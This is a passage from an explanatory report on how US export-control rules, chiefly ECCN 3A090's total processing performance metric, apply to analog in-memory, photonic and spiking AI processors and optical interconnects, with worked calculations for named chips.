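| Effective number of bits | 6 | 1,500 |

At a TPP of 1,500, the chip is outside both paragraphs whatever its performance density, because the lowest TPP threshold is 1,600. At 2,000, it is covered if its performance density is at least 3.2, and at 2,500, it is covered if its performance density is at least 1.6.

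The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition best supports a TPP of 2,000. It now counts only the inputs to the multiplication, not the outputs, which excludes the output converter. The effective number of bits is also a poor fit because it describes the accuracy of a result, which the definition doesn't mention. A digital chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers has a bit length of 8 even if the network running on it would work just as well with 5.

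The input to an analog multiplication can be assigned a bit length based on the circuit that produces it. An 8-bit input circuit can produce only 256 different pulses, and it takes exactly 8 bits to specify one of them. An exporter could object that the input is physically a pulse or a voltage, which has no bit length. But if analog inputs had no bit length, the formula would give no TPP for the arrays, and an exporter who accepts that BIS meant to count them would have no way to do so.

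However, the nominal width has to be the width that reaches the array. If the 250-TOPS chip received 8-bit data but its input converters discarded the last two bits, the multiplication would have 6-bit inputs. The TPP would remain 2,000, because the weights would still be 8 bits wide and the larger width counts. It would fall to 1,500 only if the weights were also 6 bits wide or narrower.

This approach is weakest for weights, because a conductance can take any value within its range. A maker might describe a weight by the number of bits in the software model, the number of levels it can program reliably, or the precision of the finished calculation. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports 11 bits per device for a chip by the start-up TetraMem, citing Joshua Yang, one of its founders. That is 2,048 levels in a single device,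 whereas IBM's 3 to 4 bits describe the performance of whole arrays in operation. If the 250-TOPS chip had 11-bit weights, a literal reading would give it a TPP of 2,750, even with 8-bit inputs.

For most chips, the exporter can avoid this problem by using the bit width of the weights the chip accepts from software. This number is usually in the documentation and doesn't change as the devices age. It is also harder to manipulate than a measured precision, which a maker could lower by choosing an unfavourable test.

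### Inputs fed one bit at a time

Many in-memory chips send the bits of an 8-bit input into the array one after another, so each row only has to be on or off and doesn't need a precise input voltage. To multiply 5 by a weight of 3, such a chip uses the binary form of 5, which is 101. The array computes 1 × 3, 0 × 3 and 1 × 3 in three readings. Digital logic then multiplies these partial results by 4, 2 and 1, according to the position of each bit, and adds them up to get 12 + 0 + 3 = 15.

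If the 250-TOPS chip works this way, each complete operation on an 8-bit input consists of eight partial operations, and the arrays perform 2,000 trillion partial operations a second. Each partial operation multiplies one bit of data by an 8-bit weight, so the bit length is 8, the larger of the two widths. If every partial operation counts as a multiply-accumulate, the TPP is 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, more than three times the highest threshold in 3A090. Storing each weight as two 4-bit pieces gives the same TPP, because the number of partial operations doubles to 4,000 trillion a second while the bit length halves to 4.

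This reading has some support in the text, because multiplying a one-bit number by a weight and adding the result to a running total literally fits the formula D = A × B + C, and because BIS asks for the theoretical maximum rate.

But the case for 2,000 is stronger. The formula follows the datasheet convention for counting operations, and a datasheet that lists 8-bit TOPS normally counts complete products. BIS's example also supports 2,000. Its digital chip with 600 TOPS at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, although ordinary digital multipliers also build each product from partial products, one for every bit of an input. Counting these would raise the chip's TPP to 38,400 and put much slower digital chips on the list. Nothing in the rule suggests that partial products should be treated differently in an array than in a digital multiplier.

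If a chip lets its users run networks with one-bit inputs, however, multiplying one bit by an 8-bit weight is a complete operation, which the chip performs at 2,000 TOPS. BIS requires the highest TPP for a chip designed for several bit lengths, which suggests a TPP of 16,000. Advertising can also raise the TPP, since BIS assumes that the rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims. An exporter whose brochure quotes one-bit operations is therefore likely to face questions about a TPP based on the 8-bit rate, and has good reason to request a classification.

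Partial operations are also an issue for digital in-memory chips, but bit length isn't. These chips multiply digital values with logic gates, so noise doesn't blur the values, and there is no converter resolution or effective precision that could be used as the bit length instead. A digital in-memory chip that performs 250 TOPS on 8-bit inputs and weights therefore has a TPP of 2,000.

A chip that stores its weights digitally still falls outside this group if it sums them in analog. Le Gallo and colleagues describe designs in which each memory device holds only one bit of a weight, so the weights have a clear bit width, but the array still adds up currents. These designs are accurate, but some are limited to reading as few as four rows at a time to avoid degrading the signal.

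TPP also leaves out energy efficiency, one of the main reasons for choosing analog hardware. Two chips with 250 TOPS at 8 bits have the same TPP even if one uses a tenth of the power. EnCharge AI claims that its analog circuits perform 10 to 20 times better than digital ones, including digital in-memory circuits, on measures such as energy efficiency.

### IBM's phase-change chip

Le Gallo and colleagues report a peak of 63.1 TOPS for multiplications with 8-bit inputs and outputs, which gives the arrays a TPP of about 505 at 8 bits. The TPP would be 757 using the 12 bits of the output converters, or 252 using 4 bits, the upper end of the measured weight precision. All three are far below 1,600, so the choice of bit length doesn't affect this chip's classification.

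The digital logic adds very little to the TPP. Its units that multiply and add 16-bit floating-point numbers perform multiply-accumulates in the ordinary sense. The circuits that correct the converters' output include four such units per core, or 256 in total. At a hypothetical clock rate of 1 GHz, they would contribute a TPP of about 8.

The chip reaches its peak rate of 63.1 TOPS in a fast mode that handles every combination of positive and negative weights and inputs in a single reading. A more precise mode takes four readings and reaches 16.1 TOPS, for a TPP of 129. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all of their experiments, including the accuracy measurements, in the precise mode and left improving the fast mode to future work. BIS still requires whoever classifies the chip to use the theoretical maximum of 63.1 TOPS, however inaccurate the fast mode may be.

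In the precise mode, the chip did well on small networks. It correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object, when it used two devices per weight, and 92.23% when it used one. The same network in software scored 93.67%. The researchers had added noise to the networks' weights during training so that the networks would tolerate hardware errors. When the chip used all 64 cores to caption photographs, its average scores were almost identical to the software's.

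These results are evidence against using the effective number of bits in an export control. The chip's weights were worth only 3 or 4 bits by that measure, but its accuracy was within one percentage point of the software's. A control based on measured precision would understate what a buyer could do with such a chip if the network was trained for the chip. But the largest network tested had about 4 million weights, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that the controls are aimed at.

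### EnCharge's EN100

The bit length matters much more for the EN100, which EnCharge AI announced in 2025 for laptops, workstations and edge devices (equipment that runs AI close to where the data originates). The company advertises more than 200 TOPS. EnCharge AI's *EN100* page gives the cores' efficiency, up to 40 TOPS per watt, for 8-bit computation. If the 200 TOPS also refers to 8-bit operations, the TPP is at least 1,600, which is the lowest TPP threshold. At an effective precision of 7 bits, a 200-TOPS chip would have a TPP of 1,400.

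The chip also has a floating-point unit and an embedded processor core, so it's hard to argue that it lacks a digital processing unit. But if EnCharge neither designs nor markets the EN100 for data centres, Note 2 excludes it from 3A090 at any TPP below 4,800. The exporter then doesn't need to determine the exact bit length, because even at 16 bits, 200 TOPS would give a TPP of only 3,200.

If a 200-TOPS chip received its 8-bit inputs one bit at a time and each partial step counted as an operation, its TPP would be 12,800. This exclusion would then no longer apply, and a laptop chip would come under the same paragraph as the most powerful data-centre processors. That would defeat the purpose of the exclusion, which is another reason to count only complete operations.

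EnCharge also says its technology can scale to "PetaOPS class" performance, meaning 1,000 TOPS or more. A single chip with 1,000 TOPS at 8 bits would have a TPP of 8,000 and would be on the list whatever its market. Five 200-TOPS chips on one card would stay off the list as long as each qualified for the exclusion, because performance is measured per chip under 3A090.

### Peking University's matrix solver

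The chips that Zuo and colleagues built at Peking University instead take a matrix A and a vector b and find the vector x for which Ax = b. Engineers need this in wireless communications, for instance, to separate signals that reach a base station at the same time. Each memory cell has only eight conductance levels, or 3 bits, but the system solved problems with 16 by 16 matrices to 24-bit precision.

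An analog circuit can reach a precise answer by repeatedly correcting a rough one. Take the equation 3x = 10 and a circuit whose solutions are always 10% too low. The circuit first returns 3.0. Multiplying 3.0 by 3 gives 9, which is 1 short of 10, so the circuit solves 3x = 1 and returns 0.3. The answer is now 3.3, and the remainder is 0.1. Another round adds 0.03 and brings the answer to 3.33. Each round adds a correct digit, even though the circuit's solutions are still 10% too low. The multiplication used to find the remainder has to be exact.

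In the Peking system, a resistive memory array connected to amplifiers in a feedback loop produces the rough solution. A second memory chip does the precise multiplication by splitting the numbers into small pieces. With a 4 by 4 matrix, each round added about 3 bits of precision. The system reached 24 bits after nine rounds, while larger problems took ten.

Refining a rough analog solution predates the design by Zuo and colleagues. In the design described in *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017), a conventional digital processor calculated the remainder, and the analog arrays did only the imprecise part. That processor would have its own TPP, with an obvious bit length. Zuo and colleagues moved the precise multiplication into analog arrays as well. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review, describes splitting numbers into pieces and refining the result as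 the ways to reach high precision in such solvers. It also lists the precision of the output converters as a design concern.

A classifier could find several bit lengths: 3 bits in the memory cells, about 4 in the converters, 24 in the matrix and the final answer, and 32 in the digital format to which the researchers compare their results. The 24-bit figure doesn't describe the rough solving step, though a classifier may be drawn to it because it is the main achievement. The system reaches 24 bits by performing more operations, so counting each of them at 24 bits would count the same work twice, once in the number of operations and again in the bit length.

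The TPP of the precise multiplication again depends on whether partial operations are counted. In a test with 12-bit numbers, the researchers split each element of the matrix into four 3-bit pieces and sent in the input one bit at a time, with separate passes for its positive and negative parts. Over three rounds, this took 288 readings of 4 by 4 arrays, and every result was correct. Those readings contain 4,608 partial multiply-accumulates with a bit length of 3, which together make up 48 complete ones with a bit length of 12. Counting the partial operations instead of the complete ones would make the TPP 24 times as high.

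In the solving step, the voltages in the feedback loop settle at a solution, which took about 120 nanoseconds for 4 by 4 matrices. To compare this with digital hardware, Zuo and colleagues divide the number of operations a digital processor would need for the same problem by the circuit's solution time. The number of digital operations grows with the cube of the matrix size, while the circuit's settling time doesn't depend directly on size, so doubling the size of the matrix can make the circuit look eight times as fast. BIS defines MacTOPS as a rate of multiply-accumulate computation. The solving step doesn't consist of multiply-accumulates, so it isn't clear that the circuit has any MacTOPS to report for it.

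The speed claims could also mislead someone classifying the device. According to a report on Peking University's website (2025), future improvements could make it 1,000 times faster than top digital processors such as the Nvidia H100. That figure is a projection, and the paper compares the device with a single H100 core, while the complete chip has thousands. The researchers measured response times of about 120 nanoseconds for solving and 60 for multiplying, but assumed 20 and 10 for the best case. That case involves 128 by 128 matrices, whereas the largest solving array they demonstrated was 8 by 8. When they used the measured response times and assumed 32 by 32 arrays, the projected advantage over one core at that matrix size was about tenfold.

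Zuo and colleagues put the throughput of one GPU core at a few billion operations per second. A thousand times that is a few trillion, which at 32 bits would give a TPP of roughly 100. Even if every equivalent operation counted and every projected improvement were achieved, a single solver of this size would still be far below the lowest threshold in 3A090.

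## Photonic processors and optical interconnects

Photonic matrix multipliers raise the same bit-length problem as analog in-memory chips, because the brightness of a beam has no bit length. Their rate of multiply-accumulates is also harder to interpret. It grows with the square of the circuit's size, so a moderately larger or faster chip can go from far below the 3A090 thresholds to above them. Some developers also count operations that light performs as it passes through a fixed mask. Optical interconnects use similar components to carry data between chips, but they do no arithmetic, so their control status depends on other control-list entries.

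### Multiplying with interferometers and rings

After the modulators set the brightness of the beams, the light passes through elements that apply the weights. One such element, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam between two paths, delays the light in one of them and recombines the two. All the light leaves by one exit if the waves arrive in step, and by the other if they arrive half a wavelength apart. The first exit receives a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light, where φ is the phase difference between the paths. The scaled weights of the earlier example, 0.75, 0.25 and 1, need phase differences of 60, 120 and 0 degrees.

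Other designs use ring filters, which are small loops of waveguide next to a straight one. A ring removes light of a particular wavelength and lets the rest pass. A heater or a voltage can shift that wavelength slightly, which changes how much of the light the ring removes. Each input has its own wavelength and its own ring, and all the inputs travel down one waveguide. A single detector at the end measures the total light at all the wavelengths, which adds up the products of the inputs and their weights. To get negative weights, the chip sends the removed light to a second detector and subtracts that reading from the first. A ring that sends 75% of its input's light to the first detector and 25% to the second has a weight of 0.5, and the reverse split gives −0.5.

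Meshes of interferometers work with the amplitude of the light waves instead of their brightness, so the waves can cancel and weights can be negative without a second detector. Any matrix M can be written as

M = U × Σ × V†

where U and V† only redistribute light among the beams and Σ scales each beam separately. For an N × N matrix, U and V† each take N(N − 1)/2 interferometers and Σ takes N, which comes to N² in all. A 64 × 64 mesh therefore has 2,016 + 2,016 + 64 = 4,096 interferometers, exactly one for each weight in the matrix.

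### The rate of an N × N circuit

Each output of an N × N circuit is a sum of N products, and there are N outputs. One set of inputs therefore takes N² multiply-accumulates. If the chip changes its inputs f times a second, the rate is N² × f. Some circuits can carry several input vectors at once on different wavelengths, and with W of them the rate is

multiply-accumulates per second = W × N² × f

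The table applies this to four hypothetical chips with 8-bit inputs and weights.

| Circuit | Input rate | Vectors at once | MacTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1 GHz | 1 | 4.1 | 66 |
| 100 × 100 | 10 GHz | 1 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 174 × 174 | 10 GHz | 1 | 303 | 4,844 |
| 64 × 64 | 10 GHz | 8 | 328 | 5,243 |

The first chip is far below every threshold in 3A090, although its 8.2 TOPS just reaches the 8 TOPS threshold in the much milder ECCN 3A991.p. The second chip exactly meets the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090. At 10 GHz and 8 bits, a circuit that processes one vector at a time must be at least 174 × 174 to reach a TPP of 4,800, since 173 × 173 gives about 4,789.

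An exporter should multiply by the number of wavelengths only if each one carries a separate vector through the same matrix. In the ring design above, the wavelengths carry the elements of one vector, so N already includes them. For a 64-input ring processor with 64 wavelengths, counting them again would make the calculated TPP 64 times too high.

The formula makes large circuits look easier to build than they are because it ignores optical loss. In a common layout, light crosses about N interferometers for each of U and V†, or about 350 in total for a 174 × 174 matrix. If each interferometer lost only 0.1 decibels, the total loss would be about 35 decibels, and roughly 1/3,000 of the light would reach the detectors. Weaker light makes the result noisier and lowers the effective number of bits, but it does not change the TPP.

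### Weights that change slowly

The modulators that encode the inputs can change billions of times a second, but the elements that hold the weights are often much slower, particularly if heaters tune them. Suppose the 174 × 174 chip takes 10 microseconds to load new weights. In that time it could have processed 100,000 vectors at 10 GHz.

The chip's performance as a share of its peak then depends on how many vectors it processes with each set of weights. With 1,000 vectors per set, the chip computes for 0.1 microseconds and loads weights for 10, so it achieves about 1% of its peak, equivalent to a TPP of 48. With 100,000 vectors it achieves half, and with a million about 91%.

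A large language model answering one user is close to the worst case. The chip holds 30,276 weights at a time, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 231,000 loads per pass. At 10 microseconds each, the loads alone take 2.3 seconds, and the model normally makes one pass for each word or part of a word it produces. Using more chips would reduce the reloading, but eliminating it would take about 231,000 of them.

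Training on large batches reuses each set of weights far more, so slow weight loading does not by itself prevent training. Precision may be a bigger obstacle, because training improves a network through many small corrections to its weights, and a noisy circuit can lose corrections smaller than its error.

BIS makes no allowance for any of this, since MacTOPS is a theoretical peak. The metric also overstates the useful speed of digital chips, which often wait for data from memory. But a photonic chip whose weights are slow to update can fall short of its peak by a factor of 100 on ordinary work, and two photonic chips with the same TPP can differ in useful speed by almost as much.

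### Lightmatter's processor and PACE

The US company Lightmatter described a photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025. The processor ran neural networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of digital hardware on many tasks. The company reports 65.5 TOPS in adaptive block floating point, a 16-bit format in which a group of numbers shares one scale factor and each number has only a short value of its own.

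The rate agrees with the formula. The processor's four 128 × 128 photonic circuits perform 4 × 128² = 65,536 multiply-accumulates per set of inputs. At 500 million sets a second, that is 32.8 MacTOPS, or 65.5 TOPS. At 16 bits, the TPP is about 1,048. An exporter could argue for a shorter bit length because the shared scale factor is not part of each input, but that would only lower the TPP, which is already below 1,600.

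The processor has six chips in one package, four photonic and two digital. TPP applies to a single integrated circuit, so the exporter has to decide whether the package is one integrated circuit or six. ECCN 3A090 refers to a note under ECCN 3A001.a for examples of integrated circuits. The version of that note in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) includes multichip, hybrid, three-dimensional and optical integrated circuits. This is good evidence that the whole package is one item with a TPP of 1,048. If the photonic chips were sold separately, each would have a TPP of 262, and the exporter would have a stronger case that the chip had no digital processing unit.

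Because TPP is calculated for the whole package, later versions could reach the thresholds without a new kind of circuit. Four 128 × 128 circuits would reach a TPP of 4,800 at 16 bits with an input rate of about 2.3 GHz. At the current input rate, the package would need about 18 of the present circuits.

The photonic computing company Lightelligence also published its PACE accelerator in *Nature* in 2025. PACE combines a photonic chip of more than 16,000 components with an electronic chip that provides logic, memory and control. It multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix at up to 1 GHz, which matches the first row of the table. Its TPP would be 66 with 8-bit operands and still only 262 with 32-bit operands.

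PACE's developers emphasise low latency more than high throughput, and report a latency as low as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. They used the accelerator for Ising problems, a family of optimisation problems in which a solver repeatedly multiplies a list of trial values by a matrix and adjusts the values. Each step needs the result of the one before, so if a step takes 3 nanoseconds, a single search can make at most about 333 million steps a second, a third of the peak rate. A digital chip with a far higher TPP might still take longer per step, because moving a small problem in and out of a large processor takes time. TPP does not measure latency, but low latency matters little for training large AI models, which depends mainly on throughput.

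### ACCEL and the problem of fixed optics

ACCEL has the highest claimed rate among these devices. In *Nature* in 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported that it performed 4.6 quadrillion operations a second, or 4,600 TOPS. At 8 bits, that would be a TPP of 36,800, more than seven times the main threshold.

ACCEL recognises images. A patterned mask spreads light from a scene so that each point behind the mask receives a weighted combination of light from many points in the scene. Light detectors turn the resulting pattern into currents, and an analog electronic chip combines the currents to choose a category. The device needs no ADC between the optical and electronic stages. It takes 72 nanoseconds per image, which at the reported rate amounts to about 330 million operations.

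More than 99% of the claimed operations take place in the optics. The electronic part therefore accounts for less than 46 TOPS, or a TPP below 368 at 8 bits. Whether this figure or the one for the whole device applies depends on whether the mask is part of the integrated circuit and whether light passing through it counts as multiply-accumulate computation. The exporter also has to identify a digital processing unit in a device that its designers describe as all-analog.

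Counting fixed optics in this way can produce very large numbers for simple objects. A lens can form the Fourier transform of an image, which describes the image as a set of wave patterns. Computing that transform for a million-pixel image as a full matrix multiplication takes a trillion multiply-accumulates. At 1,000 images a second, an ordinary lens would have a hypothetical rate of 1,000 MacTOPS and a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits. A digital computer can obtain the same result with tens of millions of multiplications per image, because the weights follow a regular pattern. A lens is outside 3A090 because it is not an integrated circuit, but the example shows that the count can greatly overstate useful computing power.

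BIS's definition of bit length refers to the "inputs to the multiply operation", which gives some basis for excluding a fixed mask. A pattern etched into glass is not an input in the ordinary sense, since nobody can supply a different value. But a digital chip with a network's weights permanently built into its circuits would still perform multiplications, and BIS does not exempt multiplication by a constant.

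ACCEL's test results suggest that its claimed rate would greatly overstate its strategic importance. It correctly classified 85.5% of images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 82.0% in a task with only three categories from the larger ImageNet collection. Its speed might help a factory inspection camera with a narrow task, but a company could not use the mask to train a language model, because training requires weights that change.

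### The 600-gigabyte test

Photonic processors also have to move a great deal of data. A 174 × 174 chip running at 10 GHz with 8-bit inputs and outputs takes in 1,740 gigabytes a second and produces the same amount. Large digital chips have a similar problem when thousands of them work on one model, because they must exchange intermediate results. Optical interconnects send this data as light, which loses less energy over distance than electrical signals in copper. A modulator turns the bits into light pulses, a fibre or waveguide carries them, and a detector recovers the bits.

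An optical link leaves the data unchanged, so its MacTOPS is zero and it adds nothing to the TPP of a chip it serves. In 2022, however, its speed could determine whether that chip was on the control list, because the original 3A090 set a minimum transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. BIS calculated that rate by adding up the traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs, excluding traffic with volatile memory (memory that loses its contents without power).

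Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its processors with slower links. Its A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,992, and exchanges 600 gigabytes a second with other processors. The A800 had the same arithmetic rate, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, which took it outside the entry. The H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100, with links running at roughly half the H100's 900 gigabytes a second.

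Slower links did not necessarily make training much slower. Suppose a chip must send 60 gigabytes and receive 60 gigabytes in each training step, and its arithmetic takes one second. At a total of 600 gigabytes a second across both directions, the exchange takes 0.2 seconds, and at 400 it takes 0.3. Even if the chip cannot compute while it communicates, the step lengthens only from 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, or about 8%. If it can do both at once, there may be no delay. Training would slow more for a model that requires more communication in each step.

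In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal summary of the new rules, describes BIS as adopting performance density "as opposed to interconnect speed". Removing the interconnect test was enough to bring the A800 under 3A090.a.1, whatever its density, because its total processing performance (TPP) was already above 4,800.

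One passage in the 2023 rule contradicts this account. When a commenter asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" in 3A090, BIS replied under Topic 21 that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". But BIS replaced the whole of the old paragraph .a, whose opening words contained the transfer-rate test. The new paragraphs .a and .b contain only TPP and performance density, and their four technical notes explain TPP, peak rates, sparsity and density, but not a transfer rate.

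The wording of the entry takes precedence over the reply, because the entry is the regulation and the reply is part of the explanatory preamble. 3A090 covers a chip with a TPP of 5,000 even if its links carry only 100 gigabytes a second, and does not cover a chip with a TPP of 1,000 even if it has 5,000 gigabytes a second of optical links. The reply may have survived from an earlier draft, or BIS may have had in mind the neighbouring ECCN 3A991.p, which does contain a transfer-rate test.

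In January 2026, BIS introduced a licence review policy for China and Macau that sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second on "total DRAM bandwidth" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The 2022 test had left this traffic out because DRAM, the main working memory of an AI chip, is volatile. A faster optical link between processor and memory could therefore affect how BIS reviews an application, but a faster link between two processors would not count towards this limit.

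Links between buildings can matter under the November 2026 rule on data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP can apply to one data centre or to "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Two linked centres that each provide 7 million TPP to the same Chinese company would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. The law firm's summary gives no minimum speed for the link.

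### List entries for optical links

The transfer-rate test in ECCN 3A991.p.2 covers integrated circuits not specified elsewhere that exchange at least 150 gigabytes a second with chips other than volatile memory. A chip can meet the test without doing any arithmetic, so a hypothetical optical interface chip that sends 100 gigabytes a second and receives 100 would meet it with a TPP of zero. This listing alone does not require a licence for exports to China.

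A stricter entry, ECCN 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections faster than 2.0 gigabytes a second (16 gigabits a second) per link in one direction. An optical link advertised at 800 gigabits a second carries 100 gigabytes a second, 50 times the threshold. The control is for national-security reasons, but licence exception GBS allows shipments to a group of countries that does not include China.

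The exclusions take much of what a data centre uses out of the entry. The 2023 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts internal connections such as backplanes and buses, passive equipment, network access controllers and communication channel controllers. A plain fibre cable is passive, and a standard network card is probably a network access controller. An optical link between two processors on one circuit board is an internal connection. BIS also classifies routers and switches as telecommunications equipment rather than computers. The entry therefore applies most clearly to active equipment built specifically to join separate computers into one larger machine.

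An optical interface in the same package as an AI processor usually needs no separate classification when the package ships. The exporter classifies the complete integrated circuit, whose TPP comes from the processor. If the interface ships before assembly, the exporter has to classify it separately, checking 3A991.p.2 and the entries for its components.

### Modulators

The entry most specific to photonics is ECCN 3A001.i, for electro-optic modulators "designed for analog signals". These devices change the intensity, amplitude or phase of light in response to a voltage. The control depends on three properties:

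- The maximum operating frequency must be above 10 GHz.
- The insertion loss, which is the light lost in passing through the device, must be 3 decibels or less. At 3 decibels, half the light is lost.
- The half-wave voltage, which is the voltage needed to shift the light's phase by 180 degrees, must be below a limit. A low value means that a weak signal can control the light.

The voltage limits depend on the device's maximum frequency and on the frequency at which someone measures the voltage.

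| Maximum operating frequency | Limit measured at 1 GHz or below | Limit measured above 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 and below 20 GHz | 2.7 V | 4 V |
| 20 GHz or more | 3.3 V | 5 V |

A modulator is covered if its half-wave voltage is below either limit in its row. A hypothetical 15 GHz modulator with a loss of 2.5 decibels might have a half-wave voltage of 3.0 volts at 1 GHz, which is above the first limit. It would still be covered if its voltage at 10 GHz were 3.8 volts, which is below the second. With a loss of 3.5 decibels, it would not be covered at any voltage.

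The words "designed for analog signals" exclude most modulators in data-centre links, which switch between two or four levels to represent bits. The receiver only has to identify the level, so small errors disappear. In a photonic processor, the exact brightness or phase of the light represents a number that the circuit multiplies, so any error in it carries into the result. Its modulators therefore handle analog signals in the ordinary sense, even if a DAC limits them to 256 levels. The light is never restored to the nearest level before the multiplication, which counts against any argument by an exporter that those levels make the signal digital.

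The frequency test set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to a modulator's maximum frequency, not the input rate of the processor that contains it. A processor that runs at 1 GHz may contain modulators capable of 30 GHz. Exporters of separate modulators also have to consider what the devices are for, because the general notes to the electronics category may exempt some modulators built for a particular product. In a note on microwave amplifiers elsewhere in 3A001, BIS explains that these general notes exempt amplifiers specially designed for other applications, such as telecommunications.

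The modulator entry, 3A001.i, comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the entry eligible for licence exception GBS in its 2018 rule implementing changes agreed in 2017. A September 2020 rule introduced errors into 3A001, and BIS restored the paragraph in a December 2020 correction that it said did not change policy. An exporter who relied on the September text alone could have missed the control.

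### Converters and optical circuits

Fast converters can put a photonic processor on the list even if its TPP is low. ECCN 3A001.a.14 covers general-purpose integrated circuits that convert analog signals to digital values and then store or process them. For 8- or 9-bit converters, the control applies above 1.3 billion samples per second. The hypothetical 64 × 64 chip at 1 GHz is below that rate. The 100 × 100 and 174 × 174 chips need results 10 billion times per second at each output, so with 8-bit ADCs they are well above it. If several slower converters take turns sampling one signal, BIS adds their rates.

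If the entry applies, the chip is under a national-security control that does not depend on its arithmetic, though a maker might object that an AI accelerator is not a "general purpose" integrated circuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures the resolution of these analog-to-digital converters by the number of bits in the digital output and expressly rules out the effective number of bits. This doesn't define the bit length in 3A090, but it shows that BIS preferred the nominal figure when it addressed the same choice for converters.

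Another paragraph, 3A001.a.6, covers optical integrated circuits for signal processing only if they have at least one internal laser diode, an internal light detector and optical waveguides. Silicon emits light poorly, so many silicon photonic chips receive light from a separate laser and don't meet the first condition. A maker that bonds a laser into the package could bring the product under this paragraph.

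Chips covered by these entries can also be subject to the AI chip controls. In 2023, BIS added paragraph 3A001.z for any commodity described in 3A001 that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters in 3A090". If 3A001.a.14 applies to the 174 × 174 chip, its TPP of 4,844 places it in 3A001.z. The 2023 licence requirements for that paragraph cover the same destinations as those for 3A090.

Paragraph 3A001.z does not repeat the phrase "digital processing unit" from 3A090, so BIS could argue that an optical circuit under 3A001.a.6 falls under 3A001.z if its TPP is high enough, even without a digital unit. An exporter could answer that the TPP thresholds in 3A090 apply only to chips that have one. The classification request for a fast photonic chip should therefore mention its lasers and converters as well as its arithmetic.

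### Congress and silicon photonics

Silicon photonics means making optical circuits with the methods used for silicon chips. In October 2024, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to look into the risk that China could use the technology to advance in AI despite restrictions on conventional chips. They also asked it to look into the possible use of export controls.

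A control on silicon photonics as a whole would be hard to define, because the same manufacturing methods are used for ordinary internet equipment, sensors, photonic processors and links between AI chips. A test based on TPP would miss the links, while one based on transfer rate would cover many telecommunications products. A manufacturer can also easily reduce a link's speed to get below a fixed number, as the 600-gigabyte test showed.

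None of the main changes that Holland & Knight describe in the November 2026 rule addresses the issue. The rule's new controls include a photonic processor in 3A001.z, but not a separate optical link or modulator with no TPP.

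## Spiking processors and the multiply-accumulate count

Most spiking processors are digital, so their weights have a definite bit width and an exporter can hardly claim that they lack a "digital processing unit". TPP is still hard to calculate for them because it is based on multiply-accumulates per second, while makers rate these chips in synaptic operations per second. The number of synaptic operations also depends on how many units are active, which is partly why Intel's two published rates for one spiking system differ by a factor of about 53.

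### How a spiking neuron updates

In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, each unit, or neuron, has a running value V that changes at every time step:

V(t + 1) = λ × V(t) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + wₙsₙ(t)

Here λ is a leak factor between 0 and 1, each w is the weight of an incoming connection, and each s is 1 if a spike has arrived over that connection and 0 if not. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets V to zero.

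Take a neuron with weights of 3, 1 and 4, a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 10. If spikes arrive over the first and third connections, V rises from 0 to 7. In the next step V leaks down to 6.3, and spikes over the first and second connections add 4. V is now 10.3, so the neuron fires.

A spiking processor does no work for a connection unless it carries a spike. When a spike arrives, Intel's research chip Loihi 2 looks up a list of weights and adds them to the totals that the receiving neurons will use in the next step (Orchard, Frady and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2*). The amount of work therefore depends on how often neurons fire and how many connections they have. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on shrinking spiking networks, gives the usual count, which multiplies each neuron's spikes by its outgoing connections and adds up the results. If one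 neuron fires three times over 128 connections and another fires once over 64, the total is 448 synaptic operations.

### Conditional addition and the formula

Multiplying a weight by a one-bit spike gives either the weight or zero, so the chip needs no multiplier. It adds the weight if a spike arrives and otherwise leaves the running value unchanged. This operation fits D = A × B + C, with the spike as A, the weight as B and the running value as C, only if A is allowed to be limited to 0 or 1.

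Researchers who measure spiking networks usually count multiply-accumulates and plain accumulates separately. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a set of benchmarks for brain-inspired computing, counts an operation as a multiply-accumulate if the activation (the signal from the sending neuron) can take many values, and as a plain accumulate if it is binary. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) follows the same convention. An exporter could cite this convention to argue that a chip with only one-bit spikes has a MacTOPS of zero.

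That argument probably goes too far. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the operation by its formula and sets no minimum bit width for A. Excluding one-bit inputs would also exempt ordinary digital accelerators built for binary neural networks, whatever their speed. The leak in the neuron's update is also a full multiply-accumulate, since the chip multiplies V by λ and adds the total input. A chip with leaky neurons therefore performs some multiply-accumulates even if every spike is binary.

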